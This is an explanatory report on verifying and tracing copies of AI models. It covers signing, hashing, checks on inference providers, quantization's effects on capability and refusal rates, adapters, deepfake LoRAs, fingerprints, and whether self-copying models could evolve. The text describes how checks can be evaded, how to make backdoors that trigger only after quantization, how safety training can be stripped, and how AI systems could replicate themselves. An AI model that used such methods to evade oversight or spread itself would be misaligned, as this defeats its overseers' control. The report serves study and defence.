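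Signing has long been normal for software but is new for models. In April 2025 engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released version 1.0 of a free signing tool, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as suitable for models of any format and size. According to OpenSSF, publishers can sign with ordinary key pairs, certificates they issue themselves, or Sigstore, and the hashing scheme and signature format are the same for all three.

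Sigstore is a free service that lets publishers sign files without guarding a private key for years. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes. The signature goes into a public log built as a Merkle tree, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. In the example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a user checks a model by supplying the files, the signature, the supposed signer's identity and the provider that vouches for it. The user therefore has to know who should have signed the model, because a valid signature from an unknown account proves little.

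There seems to be no published count of how many models are signed or how many users check the signatures. HiddenLayer, which has an interest in the project's success, reports that NVIDIA's NGC catalog, a large collection of models and software, is adopting the standard. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, approved its guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), in September 2025. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) argues that users of open models run significant risks, such as an attacker replacing a model with a malicious one. It also says that attackers have already exploited some of these weaknesses, and proposes Sigstore as a remedy. This shows that the tools exist and that experts want people to use them, but it is weak evidence that many do.

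Program code can also be checked against its source. Most people download software in compiled form, which is hard to read, and have to trust that it came from the published source code. Two people who compile the same source often get files with different hashes, because compilers record things like the date and the folder names. A *reproducible build* removes those differences, so independent people can compile the source and check whether their hash matches the publisher's. Model weights have no practical equivalent, because retraining a large model would be very expensive and rounding differences would probably still lead to different weights.

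### Limits of a matching hash

A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but not that either is safe. If someone trained a model to behave badly in certain situations, every exact copy will behave the same way. A valid signature only identifies who signed the file. The hash of the weights also doesn't cover the prompt or the harness, which can put a harmless model to harmful use.

Any change to a file produces a new hash, even flipping one of the roughly 12.5 trillion bits in Kimi K3's weights. Hashes are therefore good at finding errors, but they can't reliably recognize stolen copies, because a thief can flip one unimportant bit and keep a model that works just as well.

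Searching by hash also works only on files that the searcher can read. It misses copies on disconnected disks or strangers' servers, as well as encrypted copies, which have a different hash. Many copies may therefore exist even if a search finds none.

### Why exact copies give different answers

Many people use models through an *API*, which lets their programs send questions to a provider's servers, and never see the weight files. The provider could publish the correct hash but run a cheaper model, so customers have to examine the responses.

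Comparing a service's answers with those of a trusted copy is an unreliable test, because identical weights can give different answers to the same question. Models normally choose each *token* (a word or part of one) partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the model always takes the token with the highest score, so the answers should match, but they often differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab put one question to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers.

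Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the problem to rounding, which depends on the order of additions. On a computer, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In one demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in random orders gave 102 different totals.

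According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order of the additions varies mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the number of requests affects how the GPU divides up the work. Many engineers assume the order varies because the parts of a GPU work in parallel and finish unpredictably, but the lab points out that a GPU can multiply the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times and get exactly the same bits each time. In a test by the lab, one row of numbers gave different results depending on whether the GPU multiplied it alone or together with 2,047 others. A user's answer can thus depend on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues add that in mixture-of-experts models, other people's requests can also affect which experts process a token.

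The lab's remedy is software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. If the provider and the tester both use it with the same model and the same type of chip, they can compare answers exactly. But providers use many kinds of chips and their own software, so most tests have to allow for some harmless variation.

### Testing a service by its answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers from a service with many from a trusted copy. They measure how alike two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and combine the counts into a distance:

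distance = average similarity within the trusted sample + average similarity within the service's sample − 2 × average similarity between the two samples

The distance between the two samples should be close to zero if they come from the same model. The researchers repeatedly compared the trusted copy with itself to measure how large the distance gets by chance, and set the limit so that only 5% of services running an exact copy would fail. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantization, 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It nearly always detected when the original had been replaced with a different model, except within the Llama family, where it missed about a quarter of the replacements.

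In the summer of 2024 they applied a stricter version to 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of one model differed from Meta's weights about as much as that model differs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A failure doesn't prove that a company used the wrong weights, since a different sampling setting can have the same effect. All of Together AI's services passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and says the company did not know of the research before publication.

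*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers statistically different from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

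Moonshot AI took a more practical approach after users complained that Kimi K2 worked better with some providers than with others. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that 4,000 test requests to Moonshot's own service led to 1,286 tool calls (requests by the model to run another program), all in the right format. When the author ran a specific published version of the weights on vLLM, tool calling was so bad at first that he called it broken. The weights had come straight from Moonshot, so the cause had to be in the software around them.

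Moonshot AI's first checker focused on tool calls, comparing when a provider's model calls a tool with when Moonshot's does. Moonshot's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) extended the checker to a newer model. The checker scores agreement from 0 to 1, and EvalScope, a testing program that includes a version of it, uses 0.73 as a rough minimum. Karvonen and colleagues report that some providers scored 0.61 to 0.72.

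Moonshot released a broader checker with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. Its page *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six parts, covering settings, reading text in images, other visual questions, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. Moonshot found that many bad scores came from wrong sampling settings, but also that its own service often differed from other providers' for subtler reasons. The long answers help expose quantization damage that short tests miss. Customers can use these checks to see whether a service works well, which may be all they need, but a slightly altered model could pass them. Moonshot also sells access to its own models, so it benefits when competitors do badly.

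### Checking the computation

A tester who has the weights can examine an answer token by token, using the method Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR. To choose a token at random, the serving software adds some random noise to each candidate's score and takes the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number, the *seed*. If the provider reveals the seed, the tester can recreate the noise, run the trusted copy over the same text and work out which token should have won at each position:

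gap = total for the tester's best token − total for the provider's token

The gap is zero when the tested copy and the trusted copy choose the same token, which happened more than 98% of the time with honest copies. Small rounding differences cause a few small gaps, while a wrong model or setting causes more or larger ones, so the tester can tell them apart by averaging the gap over many tokens. Because the tester already has the whole answer, the trusted copy can process all its tokens at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating them one by one.

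The test detected weights stored in 4 bits within 300 tokens, with few mistakes, but needed more tokens to detect smaller changes. When the provider stored only the model's working memory in 8 bits, detection took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the standard version of the test had to allow for several kinds of chips, it could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for one of the three models, even with 10,000 tokens.

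At temperature 0, sampling adds no noise, so the tester doesn't need the seed. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services running Llama 3.1 8B this way, with about half a million tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit original, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, the version SiliconFlow advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the gap. A dishonest provider could pass this test by running the correct model only when a customer asks for temperature 0.

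Other methods examine the *activations*, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. Activations differ slightly from one machine to another, so hashing them with SHA-256 would make nearly every honest provider fail. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) found that rounding affects small activations most and leaves large ones fairly stable. After every 32 tokens, its method records the 128 largest activations in the last layer. Storing their positions and values directly would take 768 bytes, so the method stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 258 bytes.

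The tester recomputes the activations and rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 have a different exponent. Runs with the correct model and prompt had at most 28 mismatches, even on different chips and software. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the same kinds of results, so this result somewhat overstates its accuracy. They expect minor fine-tuning to be much harder to detect, and could only just tell 8-bit calculations from 16-bit ones.

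Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations differently and is more sensitive for the same amount of data. But a provider could pass both this check and TOPLOC by writing the answer with a cheap model, then running the correct model over the finished text to get the right activations. Token-DiFR is better at catching this because it also checks how each token was chosen.

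Mathematical proofs would remove the uncertainty. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a provider can show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights, but this is still far too slow for language models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one such system, zkLLM, would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 more to produce the proof for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

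| Test | What the tester needs | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from the service and from a trusted copy | Detects a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, with 5% false alarms | About 250 answers; under $1 per audit |
| Moonshot's 2026 checker | Access to the service | No error rate given | About 15 hours on 16 GPUs |
| Token-DiFR | The weights, and the seed unless the temperature is 0 | Near-perfect for 4-bit weights after 300 to 1,000 tokens | One run of the trusted copy over the text |
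| Activation-DiFR | The weights and data from the provider | Near-perfect for 4-bit weights after 2 to 4 tokens | Under 0.5 to 30 bytes per token for a harder test, 8-bit working memory |
| TOPLOC | The weights and data from the provider | No errors in its own tests | About 8 bytes and 0.26 milliseconds per token for the provider |
| zkLLM | A proof from the provider | Exact in principle | About 41 days for 2,000 tokens |

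### Asking the hardware

With *hardware attestation*, a customer can use ordinary hashes to check a copy on a remote machine. Some server processors and recent NVIDIA GPUs contain a secret signing key from the manufacturer. When the machine starts, it hashes its software as the software loads and signs the result with this key. The customer can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the hash with the expected one. If that software then hashes the weight files before loading them, the customer learns whether the machine has an exact copy. This works for closed models too, because the customer needs only the hash of the weights.

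The hash is useful only if the customer knows what the software does, so reproducible builds matter here as well. The customer must also be connected to the machine that signed the hashes, since a provider could otherwise show the customer one server and answer questions from another. The whole check depends on the manufacturer's key staying secret, but the provider has the chip in its own building and can tamper with it.

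Honest companies have good reasons to accept such checks, but someone running a stolen model won't reveal seeds, send activations or buy chips that report what they are running. An investigator who finds a suspicious service can still compare its answers with the original model's, though the thief can make that harder by altering the copy.

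## Compressed, fine-tuned and merged copies

Copying errors are so rare that nearly all differences between circulating copies of a model are deliberate. People compress models to run them on cheaper machines, train them further for a particular job, or merge several into one. Each of these changes produces a derivative with a new hash, so finding out where it came from or what it can do requires methods other than comparing hashes.

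### How quantization changes a weight

Quantization software takes a small group of weights, finds the largest and divides the range into equal steps. It then stores each weight as a whole number of steps:

step = largest weight in the group ÷ largest whole number available

stored number = weight ÷ step, rounded

In a simple 4-bit scheme, the whole numbers run from −7 to 7. If the largest weight is 0.35, the step is 0.05. A weight of −0.12 is −2.4 steps, so the file stores −2 and the model later calculates with −0.10. The same five weights come out like this at three levels of precision:

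| Original weight | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.350 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| −0.23 | −0.229 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| −0.12 | −0.121 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.041 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0 | 0 |

The file must also store each group's step, a scaling factor like those in Kimi K3's files. In a common 4-bit layout, where each group has 64 weights and an extra offset, the step and offset bring the average to 4.5 bits per weight. The saving is still large. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), the 16-bit weights of Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, need at least two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, while the 4-bit weights fit on one.

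### The cost in capability

Models compressed to 8 bits usually lose little or no accuracy. For *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the Llama 3.1 models. An 8-bit floating-point format was effectively lossless, an 8-bit integer format reduced accuracy by 1–3%, and 4-bit weights did better than expected, often rivaling 8-bit ones.

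Agents seem to tolerate compression too. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) compared 8-bit and full-precision versions of several models on agent tasks, and only Llama 4 Maverick did worse at 8 bits. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), the 4-bit versions of three small Qwen models scored between 1.3 points worse and 8 points better than the 16-bit versions, but none of these differences was distinguishable from chance.

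A copy stored at higher precision can still be less accurate than one stored at lower precision. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B scored 95.3% at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, but only 65.1% at 8 bits. A related model fell from 94.8% to 11.2% at 8 bits. Eight bits can hold everything that four can, so the particular 8-bit method or its software probably caused the drops.

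Below 4 bits, the size of the model starts to matter a lot. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, tried several quantization methods on models that reason step by step. The ranges below run from the worst method to the best, averaged over six reasoning benchmarks:

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 61.2 to 73.2 | 45.7 to 67.1 |
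| Qwen3-30B | 74.8 | 74.1 to 77.3 | 64.4 to 74.7 |

Each benchmark had at most 100 questions, so a gap of a point or two means little. The compressed models also often reasoned at greater length, which accuracy scores don't measure. One 3-bit method made the small model's reasoning almost four times as long and the larger model's a third longer. Even at 4 bits, the small model took 292 seconds to finish one benchmark, compared with 285 seconds at 16 bits, although it produced each token faster.

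Simple rounding to 2 bits makes small models much less accurate, but retraining can recover much of the lost accuracy. In *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026), a 2-bit Qwen3-4B scored 4.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems after ordinary quantization and 78.3% after training that took the rounding into account. *ThinkBit* (2026) tested 2-bit files published on Hugging Face, which scored 1.0% at 1.7 billion parameters, 35.2% at 8 billion and 85.2% at 14 billion. ThinkBit's own retrained versions scored 73.0%, 92.2% and 94.8%. If larger models keep losing less, a model the size of Kimi K3 might lose fairly little accuracy at 2 bits, but the models in these tests were far smaller.

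A damaged copy can also make up for lower accuracy by making more attempts. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, compared 16-bit and 1-bit versions of a 27-billion-parameter model on programming tasks. The 1-bit version used less than a tenth of the memory and needed two to four attempts to match the 16-bit version's first-attempt accuracy. The method depends on tests that can pick out a correct program. Even a heavily compressed copy therefore remains useful for work that a program can check, but extra attempts wouldn't help much with an essay.

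### The cost in safety

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but they normally test this on the original model, not on the compressed copies that people run at home. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, checked 51 combinations of model and format across six models. In ten combinations, text quality held up or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B whose text quality score rose by 8.5 points. Seven of the ten used GPTQ or AWQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose how to round the weights. Four formats from another popular family, GGUF, with roughly 4 to 8 bits per weight, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 percentage points in every model.

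*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found smaller effects in both directions when it compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantized versions on the same prompts. In one test, 8-bit versions got a different verdict from the original on 3 to 10% of the prompts, but the changes in the two directions nearly canceled out, leaving no significant overall shift in any of them. At 4 bits, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of prompts written to get around its refusals, down from 45.0%. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In a harder test, a Qwen model gave harmful answers to 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. The third model showed no significant change.

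Kaya tested whether any errors of that size would have the same effect by replacing the rounding errors with random ones of equal size. The random errors shifted the models in both directions, and the average shift was close to zero. When Kaya reversed the sign of the real errors, the estimated shift also reversed, though neither reversal was statistically significant on its own. The effect therefore seems to come from the exact pattern of rounding in a given file.

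This would help explain why the two studies disagree even about the same model. Kadadekar's GPTQ and AWQ versions of Llama 3.2 3B refused 21 to 23 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's default 4-bit version refused more often. The studies also used different prompts. Each has a single author. Both cover only models up to about 7 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how a very large model would behave.

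The choice of method can affect safety more than the number of bits. *Q-resafe* (2025) fine-tuned a compressed Llama model on ordinary conversations and scored how unsafe its answers were (lower is better). The model scored 18.5 at 4 bits and 17.1 at 8 bits with one method, and 42.5 and 41.7 with another. Someone can also exploit the rounding. Kaya cites work by Egashira and others on models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once a user quantizes them, so a safety test of the published file would miss the problem.

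### Fine-tuning, adapters and merges

*Fine-tuning* is further training on new examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it produces a complete new set of files as large as the original.

An *adapter* is much smaller because it leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction to them. The usual kind is called LoRA, for "low-rank adaptation". A model's weights sit in large tables, and LoRA writes the correction to each table as the product of two thin ones:

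new weights = original weights + B × A

A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, together they have 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 as many. An adapter for 128 such tables in a model with seven billion parameters would have 16.8 million numbers, which would take up 34 MB at 16 bits each.

*Merging* combines models of the same design without any training. The simplest way is to take a weighted average of each weight:

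merged weight = share × weight in model 1 + (1 − share) × weight in model 2

Other merging methods add up the changes that fine-tuning made to several copies of the same base model. Either way, the merged model is as large as one of the models that went into it.

| Derivative of a 7-billion-parameter model | What the file contains | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune, 16 bits | Every weight | 14 GB |
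| Merge, 16 bits | Every weight, blended | 14 GB |
| Quantized copy, 4.5 bits | Every weight, rounded, and the steps | 3.9 GB |
| Adapter, 16 bits | Only the corrections | 34 MB |

Sending the adapter over a home connection that uploads at 10 megabits per second takes 27 seconds, while sending the full fine-tune takes more than three hours. The recipient also needs the base model, which is free to download if it is open-weight. The adapter can stay in a separate file while the model runs, so a scan that hashes only the base weights would match them to a harmless model even if the adapter makes the running system harmful.

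Kaya notes that someone who has open weights on their own machine can also remove the safety training directly, and that this is cheap compared with training a model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning made models less safe even when no one intended it, and that the content or format of the new training data seemed to be the main cause. The refusal rates of quantized copies therefore matter for ordinary users, who expect a safe model, but a high rate does not prevent someone with the weights from making a harmful one.

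### How derivatives multiply

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest survey of public derivatives. It uses the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to link derivatives to the parents that their uploaders named. This gave 191,072 fine-tuning links between a parent and a child. The links formed 40,922 chains that reached a grandchild and 10,965 that reached a great-grandchild. Some models were nearly 40 generations from their first ancestor, with each generation deliberately altered rather than just copied.

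Most families spread from a few popular parents. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants at the time of the survey, of which 18 came directly from the original. Thirteen of the 18 were quantized copies, and none of those had children. The other five were fine-tunes, and the remaining 128 models all descended from two of them. People apparently use quantized copies as they are and build new models from fine-tunes.

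Information about a model gets lost as people make derivatives of it. In 15% of parent-child pairs, the child had a different license, most often a less restrictive one, and in some cases this change may have violated the parent's terms. A child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's, and roughly 30% of derivatives had text labeled as automatically generated. A warning attached to the original model could easily disappear within a generation or two.

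The survey counts only the links that uploaders recorded, so it misses models whose uploaders hid or omitted their origin. It also treats differently sized models from one developer as separate families. Its measure of family resemblance compares the models' descriptions, not their weights.

Counting downloads gives different proportions from counting models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face and quantized ones for only 4%. Models altered two or more times made up 7%.

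The best count of harmful derivatives is for image models. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute searched Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for variants tagged "Celebrity". Nearly all of these make realistic pictures of a particular person. They found 34,439 variants with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022, or about 430 downloads each. Uploaders had tagged 80% of the variants as LoRA adapters. Some creators say they trained theirs on as few as 20 pictures, and one online tutorial advertises training in 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

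In a second part of the study, the researchers hand-labeled 15,349 variants of two widely used families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They identified 2,083 deepfake variants, 96% of which targeted women. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai were deepfake models. A small number of people uploaded many of the variants. Of the 2,804 users who had uploaded a "Celebrity" variant, one had uploaded 975, while almost half had uploaded only one.

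These numbers don't show how many people used the models or how many images they made. One person may download a file several times, or download it once and share it with a private group, and neither site can track what happens after a download. A variant may never be run, or it may produce thousands of images. Civitai reports downloads over a model's lifetime and Hugging Face only those of the past month, so their totals can't be compared directly. The researchers made no images, for ethical reasons, and judged each variant by its name, tags and description. Unpublished variants are missing, and the researchers expect these to include the worst ones.

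### Tracing an altered copy to its source

Someone who has the weights of both models can compare them directly. A common measure is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in exactly the same proportions and close to 0 for unrelated ones:

similarity = sum of the products of matching weights ÷ (length of list 1 × length of list 2)

Here the length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries. In the earlier example with five weights, the 4-bit version has a similarity of 0.998 to the original, and even the 2-bit version has 0.94, so quantization barely hides where a model came from.

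But the measure compares weights position by position. If the order of the five weights is reversed, the similarity drops to 0.02. In a real network, someone can reorder the units within a layer and adjust the next layer to match, which moves many weights without changing any answer. *SELF* (2025) therefore compares properties of the weight tables that reordering leaves unchanged. It reports that its fingerprint also survived pruning, which removes parts of a network, and fine-tuning so heavy that it badly damaged the model.

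Other weight-based measures are less robust. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that scores on two of them dropped clearly for some heavily fine-tuned models. Its own method compares the models' computations instead, and the scores stayed close to 1 for every fine-tuned model tested. All of these methods produce a score, so the error rates depend on where the tester sets the cutoff.

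Developers can also prepare for theft by planting a *fingerprint* in a model before anyone else gets it. For example, they can train it to give an odd answer to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can later test a suspicious service without seeing its weights. Using several prompts makes false alarms rare. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the expected answer to each of three independent prompts, it would match all three by accident only once in a billion tests.

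The bigger problem is missed copies, since further training can erase the fingerprints that earlier training planted. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on public datasets completely erased one earlier kind of fingerprint and made another unreliable, and that merging with a second model quickly erased both. *EverTracer* (2025) found that some fingerprints had a detection rate of 0% after more fine-tuning, so the test missed every copy. Compression does less damage. In *FPEdit* (2025), nearly all fingerprints survived quantization and more than 90% survived the removal of 5 to 20% of the model's structure, though merging diluted them. Each of these three papers presents a new method and reports that it does better than older ones, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

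Without a planted fingerprint or access to the weights, a copy can only be identified from its answers. The tests in the previous section detect small differences between a service and the original, so a quantized copy should fail them. A provenance test is meant to recognize a related model despite such changes, by measuring whether two models agree more often than unrelated models do. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this can fail when extensive changes make a true descendant answer too differently, or when two independently developed models happen to answer alike. Using more prompts reduces chance errors but doesn't fix either problem.

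*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) gives error rates for one such test. The researchers mixed two true relatives of a model with 48 unrelated candidates and used the method to identify the relatives. It found both in 96% of cases and selected 2.1 models on average. That is about one wrong selection in every six cases, or a false-positive rate of around 0.3% per unrelated candidate.

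Such a rate is fine for checking a few suspects but a problem in a large search. It would produce about 6,000 false matches across the 1.86 million models in the Hugging Face survey. An investigator would have to check the matches with a stronger method, such as comparing weights, which is possible on Hugging Face because the files are public.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it usually survives | What can defeat it |
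|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file | Nothing | Any change |
| Weight similarity | Both sets of weights | Quantization, light fine-tuning | Heavy fine-tuning or reordering, for some measures |
| Planted fingerprint | A secret planted in advance, and access to answers | Quantization, moderate pruning | Fine-tuning and merging, for many fingerprints |
| Comparison of answers | Answers from both models and from unrelated ones | Small changes | Extensive changes, or unrelated models that answer alike |

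### When a derivative is still the same model

A ban or recall needs a rule for which derivatives it covers, and the sensible rule depends on what made the original model dangerous. A list of hashes would miss every altered copy. A rule covering every descendant would be easy to state but would include harmless models several alterations away from the original. Enforcing it would also depend on records of which model each one came from, and these are often missing.

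A 4-bit copy keeps nearly all of the original model's ability, so it should count as the same model when the danger is something the original can do, such as help with building a weapon. The same should apply to a fine-tuned copy unless tests show the ability is gone. Refusals are poor evidence that it is gone, because the next holder can remove them.

The deepfake variants are different because the harm comes from the alteration. A ban on them should cover the adapter and any model it was merged into, but the base model can stay available. If a developer recalls a model because it refuses too few harmful requests, quantized copies need separate tests, since Kadadekar and Kaya both found that refusals can differ from one file to the next.

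Merged models are the hardest to classify. If someone averages a banned model equally with an unrelated one of the same design, half of each weight comes from the banned model. After ten such merges, each with a new unrelated model, the share is 1 in 1,024. No step in this series marks the point where the result stops being the banned model, and the share doesn't measure how much of the dangerous ability is left. A single merge of unrelated models may well ruin the result, whereas a merge of two closely related models can keep almost everything they have in common. A regulator would therefore learn more from testing what a merged model can do than from tracing its ancestry.

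## Whether copying errors let models evolve

Nearly every altered model in circulation is the work of someone who wanted to alter it. Living things change without anyone intending it, because errors in copying DNA create new variants, and some of these leave more descendants than others. If self-copying AI systems changed in the same way, a harmful one could get better at spreading or at avoiding removal with each generation. There is a short argument that this can't happen:

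1. Evolution by natural selection needs things that reproduce, differences that their offspring inherit, and some effect of those differences on the number of surviving offspring.
2. Exact copies have no differences.
3. A model that copies its weight file makes exact copies.
4. So a model that reproduces by copying its weight file does not evolve.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) makes this argument and then tests other ways a model could reproduce. The idea that copying can be too accurate is much older. In *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (1971), the chemist Eigen wrote that perfect copying would be "without any usefulness for further evolution". Selection could then only choose among the variants that already existed. For instance, if several fine-tuned versions of a model escaped together, the one that copied itself most often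 would become the most common, but no new versions would appear.

The first premise is a standard definition, and the second follows from the meaning of "exact". The argument therefore depends on whether file copies are exact and whether a copied system inherits anything besides the file.

### The error threshold

Eigen wanted to know how long a molecule such as RNA could get before copying errors destroyed the information in it. Suppose the best type makes *s* copies for every copy that a faulty version makes, and each symbol has a chance *u* of coming out wrong. In a sequence of *L* symbols, the share of copies without any error is:

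exact share = (1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

The best type survives only if its higher output makes up for the copies it loses to errors, so *s* times the exact share has to be more than 1. Rearranging this gives the *error threshold*:

u < ln(s) ÷ L

A type that makes twice as many copies as its faulty versions can persist with an average of up to 0.69 errors per copy (the natural logarithm of 2), whatever its length. This simplified limit assumes that all faulty versions are equally bad and that no error reverses another. Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014) note in *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* that an error rate of 1% limits an RNA molecule to about 100 letters. A 1 TB file has 8 trillion bits, so its limit is much stricter, at about 9 errors per 100 trillion bits.

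A plain TCP transfer at the worst error rate estimated in 2000 would flip 86 bits per copy, more than a hundred times this limit. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) distinguishes the loss of the best type, which is replaced by types that tolerate errors better, from extinction, which happens when no type leaves enough working copies to replace itself. The exact original of a weight file would be lost, but the copies wouldn't die out, because nearly all of the slightly damaged versions would still work.

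Harmless errors loosen the limit because only the harmful ones count against the type. Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, worked out a formula for this. If *h* is the share of errors that are harmless and errors are rare, it comes to:

u < ln(s) ÷ (L × (1 − h))

If 99% of bit flips are harmless, a 1 TB model can tolerate 69 flips per copy instead of 0.69. The experiment on the small model OPT-125M suggested that only about one flip in four million ruined the model, which would raise the limit to 2.8 million flips per copy. That limit is surely too high for a long line of copies, because it counts only flips that ruin a model at once, and millions of slightly harmful ones would add up over generations.

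Biologists disagree about how much harmless errors help real molecules. According to *Chance and Necessity in Evolution*, a working type can survive any error rate if more than 1/*s* of errors are harmless, or half when *s* is 2. Takeuchi and colleagues reject an earlier formula of this kind because copies near the threshold often contain several errors, all of which must be harmless. Szilágyi and colleagues cite thresholds for two real RNA enzymes that rise when harmless errors are counted, from 0.033 to 0.053 errors per letter for one and from 0.042 to 0.144 for the other. *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* reports a gain of only a few percent in its main models.

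The dispute matters less for AI models, because far more changes are harmless in weights than in RNA. In Takeuchi and colleagues' simulations, about 40% of changes to RNA were harmless. The formula also may not apply to weights. *The mathematics of Darwin’s theory* reports that there is no error threshold on smooth "fitness landscapes", where small changes have small effects on reproduction. Most bit flips in a model's weights probably have small effects too.

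The threshold doesn't matter if a program checks each copy against the original file's hash and resends damaged chunks, because no errors are then passed on. Errors could build up over generations only if each machine instead checked new copies against a hash of its own file, which might already be damaged.

Even those errors would be poor material for evolution. If every copy had one random bit flip, a particular useful flip would occur about once in eight trillion copies. Eigen thought evolution worked best when copying was only just accurate enough to preserve the best type, and checked file copying is far more accurate than that. So the third premise holds well enough for practical purposes.

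### Models that rebuild themselves by training

In Hintze's first experiments, each model writes out a short program, its *genome*, which trains a new model to write out the same program. The models cannot copy their weight files. A surrounding program, which Hintze calls the box, runs each step and keeps the models off the network. Each new model chooses characters partly at random, so it sometimes makes mistakes, which are the mutations.

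The simplest genome was 1,791 bytes long and trained a network with about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze followed it for three generations of 20 offspring each, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. All the others had fatal mutations. In one, the program saved the new model under a misspelled name, so the box couldn't find it. If the errors were spread evenly, 14 exact copies out of 20 would mean about one wrong byte in 5,000, a very high error rate for file copying.

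When every mutation is fatal, a line survives as long as each member leaves more than one exact copy on average. At 70% accuracy, two offspring each would be enough. But such a line can't improve, because no altered version lives to reproduce. Hintze therefore added 1,027 bytes of comments, text in the program that the computer ignores. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs." and the program still worked. All 20 of its offspring inherited this harmless mutation, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

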